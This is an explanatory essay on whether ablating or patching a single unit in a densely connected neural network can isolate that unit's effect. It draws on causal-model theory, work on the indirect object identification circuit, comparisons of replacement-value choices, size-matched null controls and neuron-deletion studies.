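# Whether intervening on a single unit of a densely connected neural network can isolate that unit's effect

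## What does it mean to intervene on one unit, and what would count as isolating its effect?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its activation. A common function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in a densely connected network each neuron receives the activations of every neuron in the previous layer.

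Because nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, the function of a given neuron isn't known in advance. Researchers try to discover it by silencing the neuron, or replacing its activation with another value, and observing how the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with the study of brain lesions, which neuroscientists use to work out what a damaged region did. They also note that when many neurons represent information jointly, disabling one disrupts how all the others interact, which makes it hard to tell which part of the damage to attribute to the missing neuron.

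In a network with 1,000 neurons in every layer, one billion paths connect two neurons that are four layers apart, because a signal can go through any neuron in each of the three layers between them (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). In general, two neurons k layers apart in layers of width n have n^(k−1) paths between them. Silencing a neuron between them removes the paths that run through it and leaves the others. It may also switch later ReLUs on or off, which opens or closes paths that never ran through the silenced neuron.

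Much of the research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Layers add to this list and never replace it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the rule as

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention part adds and m_l is what its MLP adds. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which carries information from other token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small block of densely connected neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

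Every part adds its output to the stream, so a signal can always go around it. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. A signal can pass through or around each of those 24 parts, which makes 2^24 routes, or nearly 17 million, even without counting each attention head separately. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the routes around the component under study the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

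Attention heads and directions in activation space are as natural to intervene on as neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons' activations. Here, "unit" means any of the three.

### The network as a structural causal model

Observing a unit is not enough to establish what it does. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the text off a group of activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may or may not be used later in the network. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but this would be no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

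James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses an older example of correlation without causation. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings on storms, so the needle predicts storms. If someone sets the needle by hand, without regard to the weather, its position no longer depends on the air pressure and no longer correlates with storms. Two neurons that respond to the same word in a prompt may likewise be correlated without either influencing the other.

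Structural causal models make the difference between observing and setting exact. Such a model has outside variables, whose values come from beyond the model, and inside variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. An arrow from every cause to the variable it helps to determine turns the equations into a graph. A trained network fits this format with hardly any translation. The input is the outside variable, the activations and the output are the inside variables, and the program supplies the equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a minimal case with three equations,

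H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

in which X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two layers and Y is the output. The network adds no randomness of its own, so a given input always produces the same activations and the same output.

In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, the intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z′ and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into Z but keeps the arrows out of it. Variables downstream of Z then take whatever values their unchanged equations give. This assumes that one equation can change without changing the others, an assumption known as modularity, which philosophers dispute for systems in general. An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a unit's contribution, in the simplest case do(unit = 0). Activation patching sets the unit to the value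 it took when the network ran on a different input.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a numerical example of an intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and has to determine whether both are true. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, feed the output O = h1 + h2 − 1.8, and a value above zero counts as "true". On the input (0, 1), h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, so the output is −1.2, which correctly counts as "false". Setting h1 to 1.34, written do(h1 = 1.34), leaves h2 at 0.94 but raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

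The output moved by 1.68, exactly as far as h1 moved, because the output is the sum of h1 and h2 and neither unit feeds the other. Few networks are this easy to study. Even here, h1 never equals 1.34 on any of the four possible inputs, so the experiment put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

McGrath and colleagues remark that causal analysis of networks has almost the opposite difficulties to causal analysis elsewhere. An epidemiologist, for example, has to guess the equations, can seldom intervene and sees only a few of the variables. Someone studying a network knows every equation and parameter, can intervene as often as they like and can read all the activations at once, but there are enormous numbers of variables and they have no obvious meaning.

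### Woodward's conditions, and how software meets them

Setting a variable does not guarantee that an experiment isolates that variable's effect. Suppose a doctor chooses which patients take a drug. The drug has no effect on their illness, but the act of giving it produces a placebo effect that helps them recover. Woodward's conditions rule out cases like this. Let I be the intervention, X its target and Y the outcome.

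- M1: I is the only cause of X. It cuts X off from everything that used to determine it.
- M2: I does not cause Y by any route that avoids X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

Philosophers call an intervention surgical if it changes its target and changes other things only through the target. They call it fat-handed if it also changes other causes of the outcome by routes that bypass the target. The doctor's intervention in the example is fat-handed and violates M2.

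Outside a computer, surgical interventions take skill, and it can be unclear which actions qualify. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, argues that existing frameworks don't specify which physical actions should count as interventions. His example is a robot arm that rearranges dominoes, which acts surgically only when it does the job well. Neither problem arises in a neural network, where one line of code overwrites the number that the unit's own equation produced, as M1 requires. That line writes to no other location, which satisfies M2. Earlier units and other units in the same layer keep exactly the values they had, which satisfies M4.

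M3 is easier to check for do(unit = 0), where the inserted value is a constant with no causes inside the model, than for activation patching, where researchers often build the second prompt from the first, for instance by swapping a name. The patched value then depends on the original prompt, which also affects the output by other routes. Across many prompts, the original prompt would be a standard confounder. It doesn't bias the result as long as the researcher compares the patched and unpatched runs prompt by prompt, because the original prompt is then the same in both.

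The guarantee is relative to a list of variables that the researcher chooses. An attention head produces a separate output at each token position, so overwriting it at the last position and overwriting it everywhere are different interventions. McGrath and colleagues therefore label each variable with both a layer and a position. The list also should not include both a whole and its parts. Overwriting a neuron changes its layer's average activation, but the neuron is part of what makes up that average, not a cause of it. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* argues that the levels of a mechanism can be manipulated only through common causes, so any intervention that might reveal what constitutes what must be fat-handed. Researchers avoid this problem if they list only neurons or only heads.

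The main difficulty comes from the exception in M4, which allows causes of Y that lie downstream of X to change by any amount. In a densely connected network, nearly everything after the unit lies downstream of it. An intervention can therefore satisfy all four conditions and still change thousands of other units, each of which contributes to the output that the researcher measures.

### Three meanings of "isolate"

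A researcher who claims to have isolated a unit's effect may mean that the experiment set only that unit, that the effect reached the output by a single route with the others closed, or that the effect would be the same size whatever the other units were doing. People easily confuse these claims because they use the same word for all three. Only the first follows from how the software works.

McGrath and colleagues use two definitions from the causal literature to distinguish the routes an effect can take. The total effect of changing Z from z to z′ is the output under do(Z = z′) minus the output under do(Z = z), with everything downstream free to respond. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher sets Z to z′ and holds every other variable between input and output at its value from the original run, so that any change must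 come directly from Z.

Measuring a unit's direct effect therefore takes, by definition, more than one intervention, because we must intervene on the unit itself and on each unit that might respond. Woodward's definition of a direct cause also requires multiple interventions. As Eberhardt, a philosopher of science, quotes it, x is a direct cause of z if some possible intervention on x would change z while interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed "at some value". This definition determines only whether x is a direct cause of z. McGrath and colleagues want to measure the size of the effect, so they have to specify the fixed values, and they use those from the unmodified run.

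In a transformer, the direct effect of an ablation can be computed without those extra interventions. The final residual stream is a sum of what the layers added, so each layer's addition can be multiplied by the last matrix separately. However, the model first divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, which depends on the whole sum. McGrath and colleagues freeze this factor at its value in the original run, so that the logits become a plain sum of contributions. The direct effect is then the difference between the new and the old addition, divided by the frozen factor and multiplied by the last matrix. Isolating even the direct effect therefore requires the researcher to hold fixed a quantity to which every other unit contributes.

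A unit can have a direct effect on a prediction only if it writes to the residual stream at the position where the model makes that prediction. A head that works on the third word of a ten-word prompt can strongly affect the last prediction, but only through later heads, so its direct effect is zero. Blocking the indirect routes is therefore not a general way to find out what a unit does, because many units act only through those routes.

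The remaining idea is that a unit's effect is its own, whatever the other units are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains an argument about when this can be true. Take the equation Y = aX + U, where U stands for all the other causes. Setting X to x gives Y = ax + u, which mixes X's contribution with that of the other causes. Woodward therefore defines the effect as the difference in Y between two settings of X. The u cancels, leaving a times the change in X, which is the contribution of X alone. This works only because the equation is linear. In the non-linear case, according to the entry, the size of the difference depends on the values of the other causes, so X has an effect only relative to a background context.

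In Geiger and colleagues' network, a threshold is enough to make the effect of one unit depend on the state of its neighbour. Raising h1 from −0.34 to 1.34 always adds 1.68 to the score O, whatever the value of h2. But the effect on the verdict, which is "true" when O exceeds zero, depends on h2. With h2 at 0.94, the change in h1 turns the verdict from "false" to "true". With h2 held at 0, the same change raises the score from −2.14 to −0.46, so the verdict stays "false". In both cases, h1's effect does not pass through other units.

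A unit's effect still depends on the other units when they are held fixed, because the effect is measured against only one of many possible backgrounds. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that patching changes a component's contribution to the stream while the bypass still carries the original input. Later layers then process both together, and because every layer of a real transformer contains non-linear steps, part of the resulting change cannot be assigned to either one alone.

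### A network with three variables

A very small network is enough to pull these meanings apart. It has an input x and three further variables:

h1 = x, h2 = ReLU(x − h1), y = h1 + h2

The unit h1 copies the input x. The unit h2 is a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on x and −1 on h1, so it is active only when h1 is less than x. The output y is the sum of h1 and h2. In the intact network h1 always equals x, so h2 is zero on every input, and someone who only recorded activations would take it for a dead neuron.

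The table gives three runs on the input x = 1.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0) and do(h2 = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact run, the whole output of 1 comes from h1. If h1 is silenced, h2 computes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so the output stays at 1 and the total effect of the ablation is zero. If h1 is silenced while h2 is held at its value from the intact run, the output drops to 0, so the direct effect is −1.

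The intervention on h1 met all of Woodward's conditions, since it set h1 alone and h2 changed only through h1, as M4 allows. Yet its result depends on what the rest of the network may do afterwards. If h2 can respond, h1 appears to have no effect, but if h2 is held fixed, h1 accounts for the entire output. Restoring h1 to 1 while keeping h2 at 1, the value it reached after the ablation, gives y = 2. The change in h2 therefore adds 1 to the output, which cancels the direct effect of ablating h1.

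The effect of ablating h1 also depends on the input. At x = −1 the intact network gives h1 = −1, h2 = 0 and y = −1. Setting h1 to zero makes h2 = ReLU(−1), which is still 0, so the output rises to 0. The total and direct effects are now both +1. The same ablation leaves the output unchanged for a positive input but has its full effect here, because h2 can raise the output but not lower it. A researcher who tested only positive inputs would conclude that h1 is unnecessary.

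McGrath and colleagues use a similar toy model, in which the output is x + f(x, u) and f switches from 0 to u as soon as x departs from its normal value u. They invented f for this purpose, whereas the ReLU version uses only components that ordinary trained networks already contain. That is a reason to take the case seriously, though experiments would have to show whether trained networks do compensate in this way.

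Which of the two numbers counts as the effect of h1 depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete h1 to save computation needs the total effect, because it shows that the deletion leaves the output unchanged on positive inputs. Someone who wants to know where the output of this run came from needs the direct effect, which shows that it came from h1. Silencing h1 would have left the output the same if the rest of the network had run as usual, but would have made it zero if h2 had stayed at zero. A report that h1 "has no effect" is therefore incomplete unless it says whether h2 was free to change.

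### The indirect object task

Much of the argument about real language models concerns one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Researchers score it by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In patching experiments they often rescale this, as Asiaee does, so that 0 means the patch restored none of the normal behaviour and 1 means it restored all of it. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit, a set of connected units said to carry out the task, containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and S-inhibition heads use that information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name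 mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the residual stream at the final position, which raises the logit for "Mary". Name mover heads therefore have a large direct effect on the logit difference. Duplicate token heads influence the answer through later heads, so an experiment that holds those later heads fixed will measure almost no effect from the duplicate token heads.

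## What should replace the unit's activity, and does the choice change the answer?

In the three-variable example, ablating h1 meant setting it to 0, and the later units still received that 0 as an input. A run cannot leave a unit out, because every unit that takes its activation as an input needs some value to compute with. The experimenter therefore has to choose a value, and the size of the measured effect depends on that choice.

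Suppose a neuron h is 0 on half of a network's inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next neuron computes ReLU(h − 2). When h is 6, the next neuron outputs 4. Setting h to zero gives ReLU(−2) = 0, a drop of 4. Setting it to its average, 3, gives ReLU(1) = 1, a drop of 3. Resampling, which replaces h with its value on a randomly chosen input, leaves the output at 4 half the time and reduces it to 0 the other half, an average drop of 2. The neuron's measured importance is therefore 4, 3 or 2, depending on the replacement.

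The average and the random value give different results because of the ReLU. If the next neuron simply computed h − 2, either replacement would lower its output by 3 on average, and zero would lower it by 6. With the ReLU, the output for the average h is 1, but the average output over random values of h is 2.

These losses apply only to inputs where h is 6. When h is 0, the output should be 0, and any replacement value above 2 raises it. Counting both kinds of input changes the comparison again.

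| Replacement for h | Output lost when h = 6 | Average output lost, all inputs | Mean squared error, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average (3) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Value from a random input | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Constant with the least squared error (4) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Resampling appears less harmful than zero ablation in the first two columns and equally harmful in the last. An importance score for h means little without both the replacement value and the scoring method.

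### Constants: zero and the average

Researchers most often replace a unit's activity with zero, its average or its value on another input, according to Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Zero ablation measures what the network loses when a unit contributes nothing, and this loss includes anything the unit contributes equally on every input. A neuron whose activity always stays between 5.9 and 6.1 carries almost no information about the input, but training has fitted the later weights to a value near 6, so setting it to zero may do a lot of harm.

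In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) leave a unit's activation unchanged at the first position of the prompt, even when they set it to zero at every other position. The transformer they study receives the same padding token there every time, so the activations at that position are constant and carry no information about the prompt. Attention heads may attend to this token when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal.

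Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a unit's activity and removes only the variation. It therefore measures only what the unit's variation over a particular dataset contributes, and the result depends on the dataset. In the IOI task, every correct answer is a name. Averaging a unit over IOI-like prompts preserves whatever makes the model produce a name, so the ablation tests only how the model chooses between names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zero ablation for researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism for producing a name, and mean ablation for those who don't.

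An average can also disturb the network, since the unit may never take that value on a real input, just as h is never 3. And it can fail to remove information. Only the longest prompts reach the last token positions, so a separate average for the very last position might come from a single prompt and carry that prompt's content. Li and Janson average each position separately but pool the late ones to avoid this.

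### Values from other inputs

Resampling replaces the unit's activity with a value the unit actually takes on a different input. This shows what happens when the unit carries information about the wrong input, rather than no information. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one unit to tell them apart. Without the unit's information, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each label. If the unit receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The log loss, the usual measure of error for probabilities, is log 2 (about 0.69) in the first case and infinite in the second.

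Replacing a unit's activity can remove the information it carried (deletion) and can insert false information (spoofing). Spoofing can make the network respond as it would to another real input. It can also conflict with the information in the remaining units, so later layers combine signals that never occurred together in training.

Researchers reduce the contradiction by patching from a matched input that shares most of its words with the original, such as the same IOI sentence with other names. This tests whether a unit carries what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find units that deal with the difference between the two people, but not units that establish that the answer should be a country, since these do the same thing in both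 prompts.

A matched replacement also leaves some of the original information in the unit because the two prompts have so much in common, so Li and Janson count it as only a partial ablation. And researchers have to write new matching prompts for each task, which may be impossible for broad kinds of behaviour.

Replacing a unit's activity using noise doesn't require a second prompt. A common version adds random numbers to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the network) of the important words, then uses the resulting activations. This tests what the network can still do when information about those words is blurred, and the result depends on how much noise is added. The experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. According to *How to use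 and interpret activation patching*, the model can still produce the right completion with slightly less noise than the method originally used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the set of components that appeared important changed with it.

### The value that does the least damage

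Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by optimisation. Write M(x) for the model's prediction on input x and M(x, a) for its prediction when a unit has the fixed value a. Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L measures how far the altered prediction is from the original one and the average runs over the inputs of a task. They start from the unit's mean and adjust it step by step by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. For the neuron h, with squared error as L, the result is 4.

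This constant never gives a higher expected loss than zero, the mean or resampling. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well. A resampled value is a constant drawn at random without regard to the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Each of the four methods removes all the information the unit carried about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the minimum comes from the replacement value.

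They tested this on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, ablating its attention heads and MLPs one at a time. They scored the damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Replacement | Average damage per component | Rank correlation with matched input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Value from a random input | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
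| Value from a matched input | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation did nearly 17 times as much damage on average as the optimal constant. The choice also changed which components ranked as most important. The ranking from zero ablation agreed only moderately with the ranking from matched inputs, while the ranking from optimal constants was quite close to it.

The low figures are good evidence that ordinary ablations do a lot of incidental harm. But they may not be better measures of a unit's importance, because optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without the unit's information, and the optimisation can find a value that causes other units to compensate for the loss. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare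 mechanisms would waste capacity.

The three-variable example contains such a mechanism. Setting h1 to −100 makes h2 equal to ReLU(x + 100), so the output is −100 + x + 100 = x for every input above −100. Under optimal ablation, h1 would therefore appear completely unimportant, although it supplies the whole output of the intact network on every input.

### Which run to change, and which route

A researcher with two matched prompts, one clean and one corrupted, can patch in either direction. In both cases, the researcher runs the model on each prompt before patching and stores the activations.

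To corrupt one unit, the researcher runs the clean prompt again, overwrites the unit with its stored value from the corrupted run, and measures how far the logit difference falls. To restore one unit, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites the unit with its clean value, and measures how much of the logit difference returns. The two results can differ in size because the surrounding units are in different states in the two runs.

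Cirillo and colleagues give an example with a transformer that classifies pictures of sound. It correctly classifies one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They ran the rain recording but replaced the output of the first MLP with its output from the vacuum cleaner run. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification changed. Doing the same to the second or third MLP alone also changed it, so the first result does not show that the information was only in that MLP.

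Either procedure lets everything after the unit respond. To prevent this, the researcher can freeze some or all of the later units by overwriting their outputs during the run with the values they had before the patch. Freezing all of them gives the unit's direct effect, while freezing only some gives the effect that travels through the rest.

Edge patching does something similar by changing what a single later unit receives. The program can replace the unit's contribution to the sum that one chosen component reads from the residual stream, and give all the other components the ordinary sum. In the three-variable example with x = 1, replacing h1 with 0 only on the way to y gives an output of 0, and replacing it only on the way to h2 gives 2. Replacing it on both paths gives 1, the same as ablating h1, because patching every connection out of a unit amounts to patching the unit.

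The effect of an edge patch still spreads beyond the receiving unit, which may feed many others. Path patching restricts the change to one whole route through the network. It treats each route as if it had its own copies of the units along it, and changes only the copies on the chosen route. Miller and colleagues note that a full analysis of this kind is often infeasible because there are so many routes.

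### How much published results move

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of transformers and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in how finely they divided the network, whether they ablated units, edges or paths, what replacement value they used, which token positions they ablated, the direction of the ablation, and whether they ablated the supposed circuit or everything outside it.

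Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit to find out how much this matters. The circuit's discoverers had mean-ablated everything outside it, position by position, and reported that 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole units, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model does. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole units. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the scores, and computing the averages over a larger set of prompts raised them.

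Even when the procedure was fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% may therefore combine scores far above 100% on some prompts with scores below 100% on others.

A second experiment used a small transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler called Tracr had written it directly into the weights. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries no useful information except each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this position signal, so the connection appears necessary, while resampling replaces the signal with an identical one, so the connection appears irrelevant. Earlier researchers had compared the results of three automatic search methods based on resampling with the "true" circuit for zero ablation, and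 the methods seemed to make mistakes. When the comparison used the true circuit for resampling instead, all three methods could recover it perfectly. Both circuits are right, but for different questions, so researchers have to decide before the experiment whether supplying the position counts as part of the task.

Méloux and colleagues examined automatic circuit discovery in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For a task in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, switching only the replacement, from mean ablation to patching with matched inputs, gave an overlap of 0.571. The two circuits had 28 and 16 connections, so the smaller must lie entirely inside the larger to give this overlap. The switch therefore shrank the circuit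 without producing a different mechanism. For subject–verb agreement, the overlap was 0.96.

How the scores were combined across prompts mattered more. When Méloux and colleagues also took the median score for each connection instead of the sum, the overlap on the year task dropped to 0.086, or about 3 shared connections. The instability comes partly from the effects themselves, which vary from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. They recommend that researchers repeat the search on resampled sets of prompts and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds a tentative threshold of about 0.8. The overlap in their own repeated searches averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks.

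### Comparing an ablation with a random push of the same size

Ablating a unit changes the residual stream at some point in the network. The damage may come from losing what the unit computed, but it may also come from the size of the change if the network is fragile at that point. No choice of replacement value can distinguish these causes, because every replacement changes the stream. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the unit computed.

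Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, made this comparison for image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence and keep a running memory of it. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one block at a time with its average over 256 reference images. This adds the difference between the average and the actual output to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same list of differences in shuffled order. The shuffled change has the same overall size and is added at the same place, but points in an unrelated direction. They used ten shuffles for each block and ran the tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

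In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three versions, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled pushes lowered it by almost the same amount. Over all 12 blocks, the real ablations were on average 0.016 points less harmful than the shuffled pushes, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points less harmful to 0.016 points more harmful. In an ordinary ablation study, one attention block would have ranked as the most important because removing it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but shuffled pushes at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points.

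The control detects a block's content when that content matters. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, which use attention only, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more, respectively, than their shuffled versions. Ablating a single block did much less damage in MambaVision-T, where the average loss was 0.34 points, against 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, so there was little room for real and shuffled ablations to differ. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical gap between real and shuffled damage by the typical real damage, which gave 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. So ablation mostly shows where the stream is fragile in some networks, while the block's content accounts for much of the result in others. Accuracy figures without the control don't distinguish the two cases.

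The outcome also depended on the measure and on the reference images. In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled pushes had nearly the same effect on accuracy, but they changed the probability of the correct class by different amounts for almost every block. Kousar and Zia also ran the model on larger images. Real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled ones when the averages came from images of the new size, but no measurable extra damage when the old averages were reused.

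Shuffling also has a weakness, because it can move large values into parts of the stream that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled push caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia added a second control that keeps every value in its place and flips the signs of about half of them at random. For MambaVision-T, it led to the same conclusion. Neither control matches the direction of the real push, so if a real ablation does more harm than its control, the network may need the block's information, or the stream may be more sensitive in that direction.

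The size of the push also helps to explain why resampling is often harsher than averaging. Replacing h with its average always moves it by 3. Resampling moves it by 0 or 6, a root-mean-square distance of 3√2. The factor of √2 holds generally, because the difference between two independent draws of a value has twice the variance of one draw. In MambaVision-T, resampling reduced accuracy significantly more than averaging in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. Li and Janson would attribute such extra damage to false information in the replacement, but a larger push at a fragile place could also produce it. Kousar and Zia's resampling runs cannot distinguish these explanations because they did not match the sizes of the pushes.

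## What happens to behaviour when single neurons are removed one at a time?

Connectionists, who modelled the mind with small neural networks in the 1980s, expected that removing a single unit would change behaviour very little. In their networks many units shared each piece of knowledge, so losing a few would make all the answers slightly worse without wiping out any particular one. They called this graceful degradation and compared it to the way brains keep working as neurons die.

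Some neurons in modern networks respond to only one kind of input. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) mentions "cat neurons", which are active only for pictures of cats, and neurons that respond to sentiment or to parentheses. If such a neuron does the job that its activity suggests, removing it should harm the network's performance more than removing a neuron whose activity has no clear pattern.

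### Neurons that respond to one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on three image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). One was a small densely connected network for handwritten digits. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every place in an image. One of these had 11 layers and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other had 50 layers and classified ImageNet. The researchers removed single neurons from the digit network by setting their activity to zero. In the convolutional networks, they did the same to a filter's whole output, called a feature map.

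They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were also no more important than others.

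These figures combine the damage to all classes, so they could hide a unit that matters to only one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a unit whose removal ruined one class and spared the rest would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But this can't explain the results for digits and CIFAR-10, where ruining one class would lower accuracy by about 10 points. Morcos and colleagues also caution that some units do matter more than others, and earlier work on shrinking networks had found that the size of a filter's weights predicts which ones. They tested only selectivity for classes, so a unit that selects for a simpler feature, such as an edge, might behave differently.

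The same experiments show that graceful degradation depends on training. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, then removed increasing numbers of units in random order. These networks failed after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same unshuffled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

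Dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step, makes single removals particularly hard to interpret. A network can become robust to dropout by copying the information in one unit to a few others. Networks that Morcos and colleagues trained with dropout on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the fraction dropped in training, and then their accuracy fell quickly. Removing any one unit from such a network would probably have no visible effect, even if the network depended on the information in it.

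Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, investigated why selectivity predicts so little. They removed units in groups, because removing one usually has little or no effect on a large classifier's performance. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how active they were on images in general. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. They also trained a probe on each group's activations.

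The probes did best on groups that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. Removing the groups that responded less did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. Among the groups that responded more, most of the serious damage came from removing the one that was also the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. "Junco", a small bird, did not fall more than 60 places in any layer. An average over all selective units combines these few important ones with many that hardly matter.

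Zeroing a very active unit is also a larger change than zeroing a quiet one. Kousar and Zia's shuffled pushes would have controlled for this, but Hayne and colleagues made no such comparison. The size of the change is probably not the whole explanation, since removing groups in AlexNet that were very active but not selective did little damage. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, very active groups were consistently important, so the objection is stronger there.

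### A single weight that a model cannot lose

Some language models depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set to zero one of the roughly seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. On the test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia articles. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than this one, left average accuracy at 69.22%.

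The "super weight" sits in the last matrix of an early MLP, through which the MLP's neurons write to the residual stream. It multiplies the already unusually large activation of one neuron, producing a single enormous entry in the stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing this entry, so it keeps the same size and position through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the entry shrank by 75%.

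They then removed the weight and restored the enormous entry by hand. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. Something else must account for the rest, perhaps the smaller changes that the weight makes at other token positions.

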